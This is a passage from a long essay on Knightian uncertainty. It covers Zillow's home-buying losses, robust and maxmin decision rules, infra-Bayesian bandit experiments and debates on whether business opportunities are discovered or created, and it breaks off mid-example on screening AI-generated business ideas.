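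The algorithm may not have set the final prices either. Investors who sued Zillow allege in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) that managers who were missing their purchase target raised offers above what the algorithm and analysts recommended. A former data scientist put the average increase at 7% to 8%. If that is right, the increase could account for the entire expected loss. But another former employee believed that some of the increase reflected a forecast of prices two or three months ahead, in which case that part would also be forecast error. No court has settled the facts yet, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

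Sellers could still have hurt Zillow without changing their behaviour. Suppose an algorithm values two similar-looking houses at $300,000, when one is worth $320,000 and the other $280,000. Its valuations are right on average, but if it offers $300,000 for each, only the owner of the $280,000 house will accept, and the buyer loses $20,000. This is adverse selection, as in insurance. The houses an algorithm buys differ from the houses it was trained on because owners decide which offers to accept.

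In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found signs of this among companies like Zillow between 2013 and 2018. The companies avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to value from recorded features, and earned least on the hard-to-value houses they did buy. A house can be hard to value because the algorithm's data may not include things its owner knows, such as whether the neighbours neglect their house. Quick offers have a related weakness, according to Zhang, Lu and Gui in *iBuyer vs Agent*, because they depend on what sellers report about their own homes.

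Buchak and colleagues also modeled a market in which ordinary sales take only about 30 days. A quick cash offer is worth little to the owner of a good house in such a market, and in their simulation about 80% of the houses that a company buys after judging them good are bad. By June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about two thirds of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Zillow was expanding rapidly at the time, though the model suggests it should have bought less.

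That makes adverse selection a plausible part of the loss, but the evidence comes from earlier purchases and a simulation, not from the homes Zillow bought in 2021. Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about exactly why Zillow expanded. None of these accounts shows that sellers learned how the algorithm worked and changed their behavior to exploit it. The Zillow case is therefore weak evidence for the Lucas critique, but good evidence that a company can lose a lot of money by acting on thousands of similar forecasts at once.

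Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, thought the company could fix its forecasts in most markets. He closed the business anyway because it had to become much larger to make steady profits, and at that size another surprise might endanger the whole company. Knight had separated an estimate from confidence in the estimate, and Barton acted on his lack of confidence. After three and a half years of forecasts, he did not trust the next ones enough to risk that much money on them.

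### Predicting the response

Lucas's remedy was to model how behaviour depends on policy. A planner who understands that only surprise inflation affects unemployment, and that people will come to expect 6% inflation, will correctly predict that unemployment returns to 6%, even if she has no past case of 6% inflation to learn from. A good theory of what people want can therefore extend a prediction beyond the data.

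A bank can use the same method on loan applicants. Suppose that under its scoring rule an applicant gains $100 for each credit card he cancels, and that he values the inconvenience of cancelling at $40 for the first card, $80 for the second and $120 for the third. The bank can predict, before using the rule, that he will cancel two. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts such models, which start from what people want, with performative prediction, which assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly as the rule changes. The bank's calculation is more informative if its figures are right, but it leaves out any way of gaming the rule that the bank has not thought of.

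The people in the model also have to understand the policy. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict responses to a rule that the government announces and explains, but that no "conceivable future models" could predict responses to improvised, unannounced decisions. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, notes that other economists had applied Lucas's critique to his own remedy. Even when a rule is announced, people who have seen one change of policy may expect another, so Grossman proposes modelling the policy maker's choices too.

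Experts are also worse at identifying motives than this remedy requires. If a signal predicts high returns because the shares are risky, the returns should survive publicity, since investors will still want a reward for the risk. Publicity should help investors correct the pricing if the returns come from their mistake. Chen and colleagues sorted published signals by the original researchers' explanations. The signals those researchers attributed to risk should have lasted best, but if anything they did worse than ratios a computer had found without any explanation.

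A planner could also use a language model to predict how people will respond to her policy, by describing the policy and asking the model to answer as each of 10,000 households. Its training text probably includes accounts of the 1970s, so it might well predict that workers will demand higher wages. But this would be weak evidence of foresight, because economists had already written down the answer. A fairer test would use a policy announced after the training data ended, and would record the predictions before anyone had time to react. Adding more households wouldn't remove errors that all the answers share, such as overlooking the same loophole.

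Whether people's responses to a rule are a case of Knightian uncertainty depends on whether there are similar past responses to learn from. Someone who plans to trade on a newly published signal can now look at what happened to earlier ones and expect to lose about half of the original return. She still has to judge whether her signal is like the others, but the response is close to a measurable risk. A government that improvises a new kind of policy has no similar cases to learn from, and neither does an entrepreneur who creates the market she is trying to forecast.

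Both cases involve concept shift. Unlike in most concept shift, the planner's own decision causes the change, so she cannot wait for it to show up in the data before she decides. She needs a theory of how people will respond, a small trial, or records from somewhere that has already tried the policy.

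## 1989 to 2008: decision rules for the worst case

Ellsberg's cautious subject wanted to know how badly he might reasonably expect to do if his estimate was wrong. Economists and engineers have devised rules for calculating this that a computer can follow. If Knightian uncertainty means only that nobody can settle on one probability, a machine could handle it by considering many probabilities and preparing for the worst of them.

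In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed *minimax*, a rule under which a person with no prior probabilities chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest.

### The maxmin theorem

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived Wald's rule from axioms much like Savage's. They kept his requirements that a person ranks actions consistently and never prefers an action to one that gives better results in every case. They also assumed that tiny changes in the odds don't reverse her strict preferences and that she isn't indifferent among all actions.

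Two further assumptions replace the sure-thing principle. Under *certainty independence*, if she prefers bet f to bet g, she still does when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same guaranteed prize. The usual axiom is stronger because it also lets the replacement be another uncertain bet, which might offset the uncertainty in f or g. Under *uncertainty aversion*, if she likes two bets equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. For example, she may be equally wary of betting on black and on yellow in Ellsberg's urn. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, her chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the urn contains.

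Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who obeys these axioms acts as if she had a utility u and a set C of probability distributions, and chose the action f with the highest value of

min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

This is the *maxmin rule*. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability b of drawing black can be anything from 0 to two thirds, which gives these results:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
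|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II (black) | b | 0 |
| III (red or yellow) | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule picks I over II and IV over III, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did. It gives the same result for any range of b that extends both below and above one third, so these choices show that a person is unsure about b but not how unsure.

The experimenter tells people what the urn might contain, but nobody can tell the shop owner the range of possible odds for her new drink. The theorem derives the set C from her choices, as Savage's theorem derived a single probability. A well-informed but timid owner could have the same set as a bold one who knows very little, and that set could leave out the true odds.

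### A price on pessimism

The American economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from *robust control*, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems whose models may be slightly wrong. They developed it from the late 1990s and set it out in a 2008 book, *Robustness*. The decision maker starts with one baseline model P that she only partly trusts. She imagines that an opponent, whom economists call nature, will replace it with a worse model Q but must pay for the change. She values an action at

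min over Q of { E_Q[u] + θ · D(Q‖P) }

Here D(Q‖P) is the *relative entropy*, Σ Q(s) log(Q(s)/P(s)), which measures how far Q diverges from P. The parameter θ is the penalty on nature per unit of divergence, and is unrelated to the θ that denotes decision rules in performative prediction.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, solve for nature's choice. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes bad outcomes more likely. Putting this choice back into the formula gives the robust value

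−θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]

where the expectation uses the baseline model.

Suppose an investment gains $40,000 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses $30,000, while not investing pays nothing. In thousands of dollars:

| Penalty θ | Chance of a gain in nature's model | Expected payoff in that model | Penalty paid | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.60 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.43 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
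| 20 | 0.04 | −27.0 | 14.4 | −12.6 |
| Almost 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 | −30 |

She should invest if θ is above about 50 and refuse if it is below. Her records may support the baseline probability of 0.6, but they don't contain a value for θ. The axioms don't supply one either, just as the axioms of expected utility don't determine how much a person dislikes risk.

θ is in the same units as the payoffs, so the size of the investment also affects the decision. At a θ of 100, she would accept this investment but refuse one ten times as large, which has a robust value of about −209. Refusing the larger one may be sensible, depending on how a loss of $300,000 would affect her, which is a question about payoffs.

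This formula ranks actions exactly as expected utility would if each payoff u were replaced by −exp(−u/θ), so doubt about the probabilities and dislike of risk lead to the same choices. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on asset prices, describes a dispute over which of the two explains the returns on American shares. One model could explain those returns only if investors were extremely averse to risk, with a coefficient of around 50. Lucas objected that nobody had found such values in people's insurance or investments. Other economists replied that the same number could represent moderate doubts about the model of economic growth.

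A programmer can use the equivalence to make a machine robust in this sense by changing its rewards but not its probabilities. The equivalence no longer holds if the penalty applies only to the unknown part of a problem, such as the mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn, and not to the draw itself. The method can then reproduce Ellsberg's choices, which no change of payoffs can do.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

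In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010), Hansen and Sargent suggest limiting θ by asking whether a statistician could use data to rule out nature's model. The statistician calculates how often a test would confuse this worse model with the baseline, given an imagined record as long as the real one. An error rate near 50% means the two models are hard to distinguish with that much data, while a rate near zero means the worse model is too pessimistic to take seriously.

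QuantEcon applies this to 235 quarters of American consumption. If nature lowers the average quarterly shock by w standard deviations, the error rate is

Φ(−w√T / 2)

where T is the number of quarters and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. An error rate of 10% allows w to be about 0.17. This reduces average growth from 0.50% a quarter to 0.41%, a fairly mild form of pessimism.

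The method also applies to the investment. At a θ of 100, nature lowers the chance of a gain from 0.6 to 0.43. A test using the results of 20 similar investments would pick the wrong model about one time in five, and a test using 100 results about one time in 25. The investor still has to decide which error rate is acceptable, but a long record narrows her choice of θ. With no similar investments, the error rate is 50% for every θ, so the method excludes no value of θ. It therefore helps most when she has the kind of record that Knight associated with risk, and least when she faces uncertainty.

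### Robust machine learning

If a decision rule limits how far models can diverge from a reference model, instead of penalizing divergence, the worst case comes from a fixed set of models. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) uses this to connect robust control with the maxmin rule. Machine-learning researchers have used similar sets in several ways.

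One is the *robust Markov decision process*, which two groups of researchers developed in papers published in 2005. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a machine that moves between states, with fixed probabilities that depend on its actions. The robust version allows a set of probabilities for each move. The value of a state s is

V(s) = max over a of min over P of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

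where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and γ is the weight on later rewards. The machine assumes the worst probabilities at every step.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) write in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most research on learning in such processes assumes that the machine trains at the centre of the set. For example, a robot might train in a simulator before working in a real building, on the assumption that the building differs from the simulator by no more than a certain amount. They object that this requires a sufficiently accurate simulator, and instead study machines that have to learn directly from the real world.

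*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies the same idea to fitting a decision rule f. It minimises

max over P within distance ρ of the data of E_P[loss of f]

In the strawberry example, the probability of selling only 10 punnets was 0.3, and the shop owner's best order was 20. Suppose she allows that probability to be as high as c, with the rest split in any way between the two higher levels of demand. An order of 20 then earns at least 60 − 50c dollars on average, and an order of 10 always earns $30. She should keep ordering 20 if c is below 0.6, and order 10 if it is above. This protects her from any shift in demand within the limit she chose, but not from a larger one.

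She could try to estimate the limit. Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, let the volatility of a system vary between two bounds. To find the bounds, they suggest splitting past data into batches and taking the lowest and highest variance of any batch. If the owner split two years of sales into eight quarters, this method would prepare her for a quarter as erratic as the worst of the eight. But the set is also learned from past data, so it is vulnerable to distribution shift, and a ninth quarter could be worse.

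### Learning what can be relied on

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a machine to learn which set of probabilities is right. An ordinary Bayesian learner has its strongest guarantees when one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is unlikely if the world contains people or other machines as complicated as the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't have to describe everything exactly. For a household robot, it might give exact odds that a cup will slip but only a set of probabilities for what the people in the kitchen will do, since they may react to the robot in ways it can't predict.

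Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees what happens. Each arm has an unknown set of distributions, and an adversary may pick a different member of the set each time. The standard of comparison is the best guarantee available to someone who knows the sets:

V* = max over arms x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[reward]

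where h*(x) is the true set for arm x. After T rounds, the learner's *regret* is T·V* minus its expected total reward. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, gave an efficient algorithm for a case in which linear equations define the sets. Its regret grows roughly like √T, so four times as many rounds halve the average shortfall per round. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

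These results partly answer the complaint that someone has to supply the set in advance. The designer supplies a family of possible sets, and the machine learns enough about the right one to do well. But the true set must belong to the family, and the machine needs many rounds to learn, while the shop owner has only one.

### The 2026 bandit experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it against Bayesian ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The two kinds of agent behaved identically on ordinary two-armed bandits when they had the same hypotheses and there was no Knightian uncertainty.

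In the next test, an unknown mechanism reset each arm's chance of giving 1 point before every round, to between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points a round. At worst, this choice averages 0.3 points a round less than the first arm would have given, compared with a shortfall of 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first.

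Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. One of those pairs, 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, favoured the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first gave higher rewards for a thousand rounds. This is sensible if an adversary is setting a trap, but otherwise the agent gives up reward needlessly.

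Their last experiment does contain a trap. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which arm is better. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The reported results imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run has 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with a specific probability. Regret here is how many fewer points an agent is expected to get than someone who knows the true world.

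| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian agent that sometimes experimented did hardly better with the wrong expectation, with a median regret of 595.

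The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without knowing how common risky worlds were, but when they were rare, its caution lost more points than it saved. Even if a Bayesian agent fell for every trap in the mostly safe setting, it would lose 960 points in one run out of 100, or about 10 points a run on average. The infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40 points in almost every run.

The Bayesian agent also needed much less knowledge than the comparison suggests. If α is the chance that the world is risky, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other arm 0.3, so avoiding the trap is right whenever α is above 4%. An agent that began with even odds that the world was risky would have been cautious too, so the experiment mostly shows the danger of starting with a confident but wrong belief. Aryal and colleagues tested only small problems with a few possible outcomes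 and have yet to extend the method to large ones.

### The cost of caution

Under these rules, even a small worst-case probability can determine the decision. In 2001 the American economist Christopher Sims argued in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that central banks should use worst-case calculations to examine their beliefs, not to replace them. In his view, a bank should look at the probabilities that would justify a cautious policy and discard them if they make no sense. The investor could do this too. At a θ of 20, she acts as if her chance of a gain were 4%, although her best estimate is 60%. On seeing the 4%, she might well decide to raise θ.

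Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, looked for the minimax policy across four models that the European Central Bank used, and found that it reduced expected performance only moderately. But the probabilities that would justify this policy put heavy weight on one of the four models, so the bank would still have had to judge whether that model deserved it.

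Another reply is to use a less pessimistic rule. Savage suggested minimising the worst regret instead of the worst loss. If the investor has no idea of her chances, the most she can regret is losing $30,000 if she invests and missing $40,000 if she doesn't. She would therefore invest under minimax regret, but not under the maxmin rule. Both are precise rules for the worst case, and a computer can follow either, but someone has to choose between them.

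### Changing plans halfway

The maxmin rule can also lead a person to abandon her own plans. Suppose she holds bet III in Ellsberg's urn, which pays $100 on red or yellow. She would pay $1 to exchange it for bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow, because the worst-case chance of winning is two thirds with bet IV and one third with bet III.

Someone then draws the ball and tells her only whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100 and she has wasted her dollar. If it isn't, she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black now ranges from 0 to two thirds, and the chance of red from one third to 1. Red has the better worst case, so she pays another dollar to return to bet III. Whatever the colour, she ends up worse off than if she had kept bet III. Sims similarly objects that the maxmin rule can expose people to a Dutch book.

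She can avoid this by committing to a plan before the draw, if nothing tempts her to break it. Or she can enlarge her set of distributions until her plans agree with her later choices. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed doing this by combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. Here, the enlarged set includes a case in which the ball is certain to be red, although she knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are. She would then keep bet III throughout, which is consistent but gives up the choice Ellsberg defended. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, add that the method can leave a degenerate decision problem in their own setting.

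Infra-Bayesianism changes the updating instead. When the owner of the bet learns that the ball isn't yellow, she keeps a record of what she would have won if it had been. Counting $100 as 1, both bets earn 1 on yellow, which has probability 2/3 − b. She adds this to what each bet can still earn:

Bet III: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 at worst

Bet IV: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b

She therefore keeps bet IV, as planned. Aryal and colleagues' agent updates in this way, with an extra step that rescales the values without changing their order. To stay consistent, she must let her choice depend on winnings she already knows she won't receive. People may find that odd, but a programmer can implement it, so the objection doesn't show that machines must handle uncertainty inconsistently.

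### Outside the set

A worst-case rule protects only against possibilities included in the model. Sims complained that economists were applying robust control to small errors in their models while ignoring much larger ones. He thought the important unknowns were whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether falling prices could spiral out of control. The three studies he criticised all used approximations that ignored the limit on how far below zero a central bank can cut interest rates. In December 2008 the US Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero, and a policy that was robust within those models offered no protection against reaching that limit.

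Relative entropy has a similar gap. If the baseline gives an outcome a probability of zero, any model that gives it a positive probability has an infinite divergence. That rules the model out at any θ, however cautious the decision maker is. The infra-Bayesian agent was also limited to the possibilities it was given. It avoided the trap because its programmers had specified that the better-paying arm might lose it 1,000 points.

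Partial hypotheses help somewhat. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car that can't predict which objects will come into view. It could allow for a wide range of them without knowing how likely each is. But their theory still starts with a list of possible observations and a known reward for each combination of action and observation. It can deal with missing probabilities, but not an observation missing from the list or a payoff nobody has worked out.

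The shop owner could try to be safe by allowing every probability for every outcome on her list. The maxmin rule would then compare only the worst outcomes, so it would reject any drink that could make her lose the house, however unlikely the loss and however large the possible profit. It would still not cover a ban on the sweetener until somebody thought of one.

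## 2000 to 2014: are business opportunities found or made?

The shop owner has never sold her new drink, so she doesn't know whether anyone wants it. Thousands of people might buy it as soon as they saw it, or they might want it only after she had changed the recipe, given away samples and talked about it for a year. Management scholars have argued since about 2000 over which of these describes new business in general. A machine might find opportunities in data if they exist before anyone acts on them, but if entrepreneurs create them by acting, the data may not exist yet.

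### Opportunities waiting for someone to notice

In 1973 the economist Israel Kirzner described entrepreneurs as people who are alert to opportunities others have missed. The simplest kind is a price difference. Suppose a crate of mangoes costs $10 at one market and sells for $16 at another, and moving it costs $2. Anyone who notices can make $4 a crate, until enough people notice and the gap closes. Kirzner (1997) distinguished such discovery from deliberate search, because the discoverer notices something nobody had suspected.

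A computer that compares every price in both markets will find the gap even if nobody suspected it. Exhaustive search can replace alertness for this kind of opportunity. But a search can't find a gap in prices that nobody records, and if every trader runs the same program, the $4 soon disappears.

In *The Promise of Entrepreneurship as a Field of Research*, Shane and Venkataraman (2000) proposed a framework for the whole subject, centred on the discovery of opportunities. According to Murphy (2011), most later studies shared their assumption that "to have entrepreneurship, you must first have opportunities".

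In *Discovery and Creation*, Alvarez and Barney (2007) compare opportunities that are found to Mount Everest, which existed before anyone climbed it. On this view, changes in technology, regulation or population produce opportunities, and entrepreneurs look for them. Entrepreneurs must differ from other people for the theory to work, since otherwise everyone would see the same opportunities and compete away the profit. Evidence of such differences is mixed. A 1997 review found convincing evidence only that entrepreneurs think differently, and running a business may have taught them to think that way.

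Alvarez and Barney infer that discovery involves risk rather than uncertainty, because someone with enough time could collect the information needed to work out the odds. If so, a model could estimate demand from surveys, trade statistics and sales of similar goods. But an opportunity can exist without anyone being able to work out its odds. An oil field exists before anyone drills for it, yet a geologist may have no reliable odds of finding it. Similarly, people's tastes may already determine whether they would like the new drink, even if too few similar drinks exist to measure the probability.

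### Opportunities that someone has to make

In the rival theory, entrepreneurs create opportunities, like people who build mountains. They act, watch how customers respond and change their plans, often several times. Small differences in early choices can lead to very different businesses. Alvarez and Barney argue that no amount of time or skill would give these entrepreneurs the probabilities of different outcomes in advance, because the opportunities do not exist yet.

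Whether an opportunity exists yet is a separate question from whether anyone can measure its chances. Next year's house fires do not exist yet, but insurers predict fairly well how many there will be. Someone who had watched entrepreneurs create a hundred opportunities could likewise say something about how the next one would turn out. How much they could say depends on how closely the earlier cases resemble the new one, which was Knight's test.

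Creation theory gives better practical advice. It tells an entrepreneur to ask how much she can afford to lose, rather than how much she expects to gain. Suppose that launching the drink nationwide would earn $400,000 if people like it and lose $100,000 if they don't. If p is the chance that they like it, her expected profit in thousands of dollars is

400p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 20%. Now suppose she can first spend $2,000 on a trial batch that shows whether people like it. If she launches only after a good result, her expected profit is

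400p − 2

which is positive if p is above 0.5%. She no longer has to decide whether p is nearer 10% or 40%. A real trial would be less conclusive, and a rival might copy the drink, but a cheap experiment can still make an unmeasurable probability matter much less.

A computer could run such trials too, varying the recipe and the price and keeping whatever sells. Because the trials produce new data, the computer would no longer be limited to records of the past. However, the rule about affordable losses doesn't help the owner or the computer choose between two trials that cost $2,000 each. They would need some idea of what each trial might gain, and Alvarez and Barney say that such gains can't be anticipated even as probabilities.

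They also concede that anyone can describe a finished business as either discovered or created. The theories differ mainly in their advice. Entrepreneurs should rely on detailed plans, specialist staff and bank loans under discovery theory, and on loose plans, adaptable staff and money from friends and family under creation theory. Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein would drop the concept of opportunity because, as Klein (2008) argues, opportunities are imagined rather than discovered or created.

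### Seeds and bare soil

*A Realist Perspective of Entrepreneurship* (Ramoglou and Tsang, 2016) takes a middle position. It defines an opportunity as the *propensity* of market demand to turn into profit when someone introduces a new product. A seed has a propensity to become a flower, though it may need a lot of care to do so. Similarly, demand can be real before anyone buys anything. After the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, people made money from T-shirts with the slogan "Je suis Charlie". The sellers designed the shirts, but the buyers' wish to protest came from the attack.

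The theory also allows for *nonopportunities*, which are like bare soil that watering won't help. Ramoglou and Tsang's example is the Edsel, a car Ford launched in the 1950s that failed badly. They argue that no marketing could have saved it.

That is hard to establish, because a failure can have two causes. Let e be the chance that an opportunity exists, and a the chance that the entrepreneur succeeds if it does. Her chance of success is e × a. If she fails, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the opportunity existed at

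e(1 − a) / (1 − ea)

Suppose e is 30%. If a was 50%, her failure lowers the chance that there was an opportunity to 18%. If she was so capable that a was 90%, the chance falls to 4%. A model trained on failed products would need data on how well people had tried to sell them, which business records seldom include.

A model could still estimate e × a from data on similar products, but calling demand a propensity does not provide those data. Davidsson (2017), in *Entrepreneurial opportunities as propensities*, objects to sorting ideas into opportunities and nonopportunities, and would rather study the many ways in which they vary by degree. *Opportunities, Time, and Mechanisms in Entrepreneurship* (2017) argues that propensities are irrelevant in practice and recommends studying social processes that researchers can observe. Ramoglou and Tsang, in *Accepting the Unknowables of Entrepreneurship*,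 reply that science does not have to restrict itself to what people can observe. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't help an entrepreneur who has to decide before she can know whether there will be demand.

### Electric light

Before Thomas Edison, no company supplied electric light to ordinary homes. Ramoglou and Tsang report that about 75 years passed between the invention of electric lighting and Edison's profitable version of it.

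A forecaster in 1878 who had a modern computer and every gas bill in New York could estimate how much people paid for light and how many would switch to something cheaper and equally bright. She could find the streets where a power station would have the most customers and, given the prices of copper and coal, simulate the cost of a network. But someone would have to make a new filament to find out how long it would burn, and wire some houses to find out whether families would trust the wires in their walls.

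Her forecast would depend heavily on how she described the product. She could call it "electric lighting", whose 75 years without a profit would suggest that the next attempt would fail too, or "a new source of light for people who already pay for light", which had a large market. She would do better to work out why earlier lamps had been unprofitable and check whether the reasons still held. She would need a theory of costs to do this, but a machine could in principle develop one too.

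Edison also had to overcome public scepticism, partly by making details of his system resemble familiar technology. Ramoglou and Tsang conclude that he realised the opportunity but did not create it, because even he could not have made just any product succeed. Creation theorists can reply that nobody knew what the product was until he finished designing it. On both views, the forecaster would have needed the same experiments.

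A forecast of the demand for light would also have missed most of the wires' eventual value, because once homes had electricity, people used it for irons, fans and radios too.

### Uses that nobody can list

Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, argue that nobody could have listed such uses in advance. Their example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door open or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Its owner could rent out the spear for a share of the catch. They claim that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, and that without a full list of outcomes, nobody can assign probabilities to them.

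Felin and colleagues criticise a common model of business strategy, in which a firm explores a landscape. Each point is a combination of choices, and its height is the profit. A hundred yes-or-no choices give about 10³⁰ points, too many for any computer to check, so in this model the difficulty is the amount of calculation. Felin and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the landscape is incomplete and grows as people act. They compare this to evolution. Some fish had lungs that partly filled with water and became swim bladders, which control how the fish floats. Bacteria can also live in a swim bladder, a possibility that did not exist before swim bladders did.

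The claim about algorithms is true only in a limited sense. A simple program can print every possible string of letters and spaces, in order of length. Given enough time, it will print a description of every use that can be put into words. But there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The program does not separate the uses from the nonsense, so the hard part is recognising a good use.

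The claim about probabilities is too strong. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. It is roughly

n₁ / n

where n is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If 200 customers report how they use a tool, and ten of the uses appear only once, the chance that the next customer reports a new use is about 5%. The manufacturer doesn't need to know what that use will be.

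This method assumes that the next customer resembles the earlier ones, so it fails if the tool reaches a different kind of buyer. It also does not estimate what a new use would be worth. But it shows that some probabilities can be estimated even when the list is incomplete, and a machine can apply it as easily as a person can.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

In 2014 Felin and colleagues doubted that computers could produce anything really new. Felin and Holweg later applied a similar argument to language models in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that AI predicts from past data and is therefore largely backward-looking and imitative, while people form theories about what could be true and then test them with experiments. They say new knowledge often starts from a *data-belief asymmetry*, in which someone believes more than the evidence supports.

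Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896, and in 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of large crowds. The *New York Times* estimated that success might take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903.

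The brothers had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds position their wings in a turn, requested records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. They measured lift and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg conclude that someone who simply followed the evidence would have given up, and that the brothers' belief led them to find better evidence.

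The example does show that data are of little use without some idea of which ones matter. LeConte put flying machines in a class with birds, but the limit that muscles place on a bird's weight need not apply to an engine. The Wrights looked at how air moves over a wing, which is much the same for a bird, a glider and an aeroplane. Knight had made a similar point about choosing a class of cases.

The Wrights' case is weaker evidence that people must believe more than the data support. Felin and Holweg, citing Ramsey, measure a belief by how willing someone is to act on it. But by that measure, a person who stakes $1 to win $99 need only think her chance is 1%. The Wrights' early tests cost little compared with the value of flying, so a small chance of success could justify them, just as it justified the shop owner's trial batch. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief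 that flight is possible", but he did not say it was likely. Lilienthal and Langley had believed in flight too. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions.

Their other argument is a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything written by 1633. Its output would be that Galileo was wrong, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that such a model outputs the most frequent claim as the true one.

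This describes how a model might answer a simple question, but not everything it can learn. To predict the next word in a book by Copernicus, a model has to follow an argument rejected in most other books. Developers also train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, which rewards an answer for being correct rather than common. Galileo also had evidence from his telescope, which showed that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. The traditional system could not explain this. A fairer test would give the model those observations and ask which systems they rule out.

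AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model could not solve new problems or produce new knowledge, except by a fluke, no longer holds. They were writing about the models of early 2024 and allowed that later ones might reason as people do.

A proof differs from a business, though, because a computer can check it in hours without using up anyone's savings. A machine can therefore succeed by proposing a thousand faulty proofs and one good one, while an entrepreneur who launches that many bad products will go bankrupt long before she reaches a good one.

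### When ideas are cheap

Ramoglou, Yanto Chandra and Qian Jin take up this problem in *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, published in the Journal of Management Studies. They argue that generative AI has made business ideas plentiful, so the hard part is now telling real opportunities from merely plausible ones. In their example, an entrepreneur asks an AI system to find a gap in the market for health supplements. The data on customers and competitors look convincing, so she spends a year and her savings on the product, then learns that the gap never existed.

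Some arithmetic shows when a longer list of ideas helps. Suppose one in ten of an entrepreneur's own ideas is a real opportunity, and one in a hundred of a machine's is. She screens both lists with a method that passes 80% of real opportunities and 10% of the other ideas.

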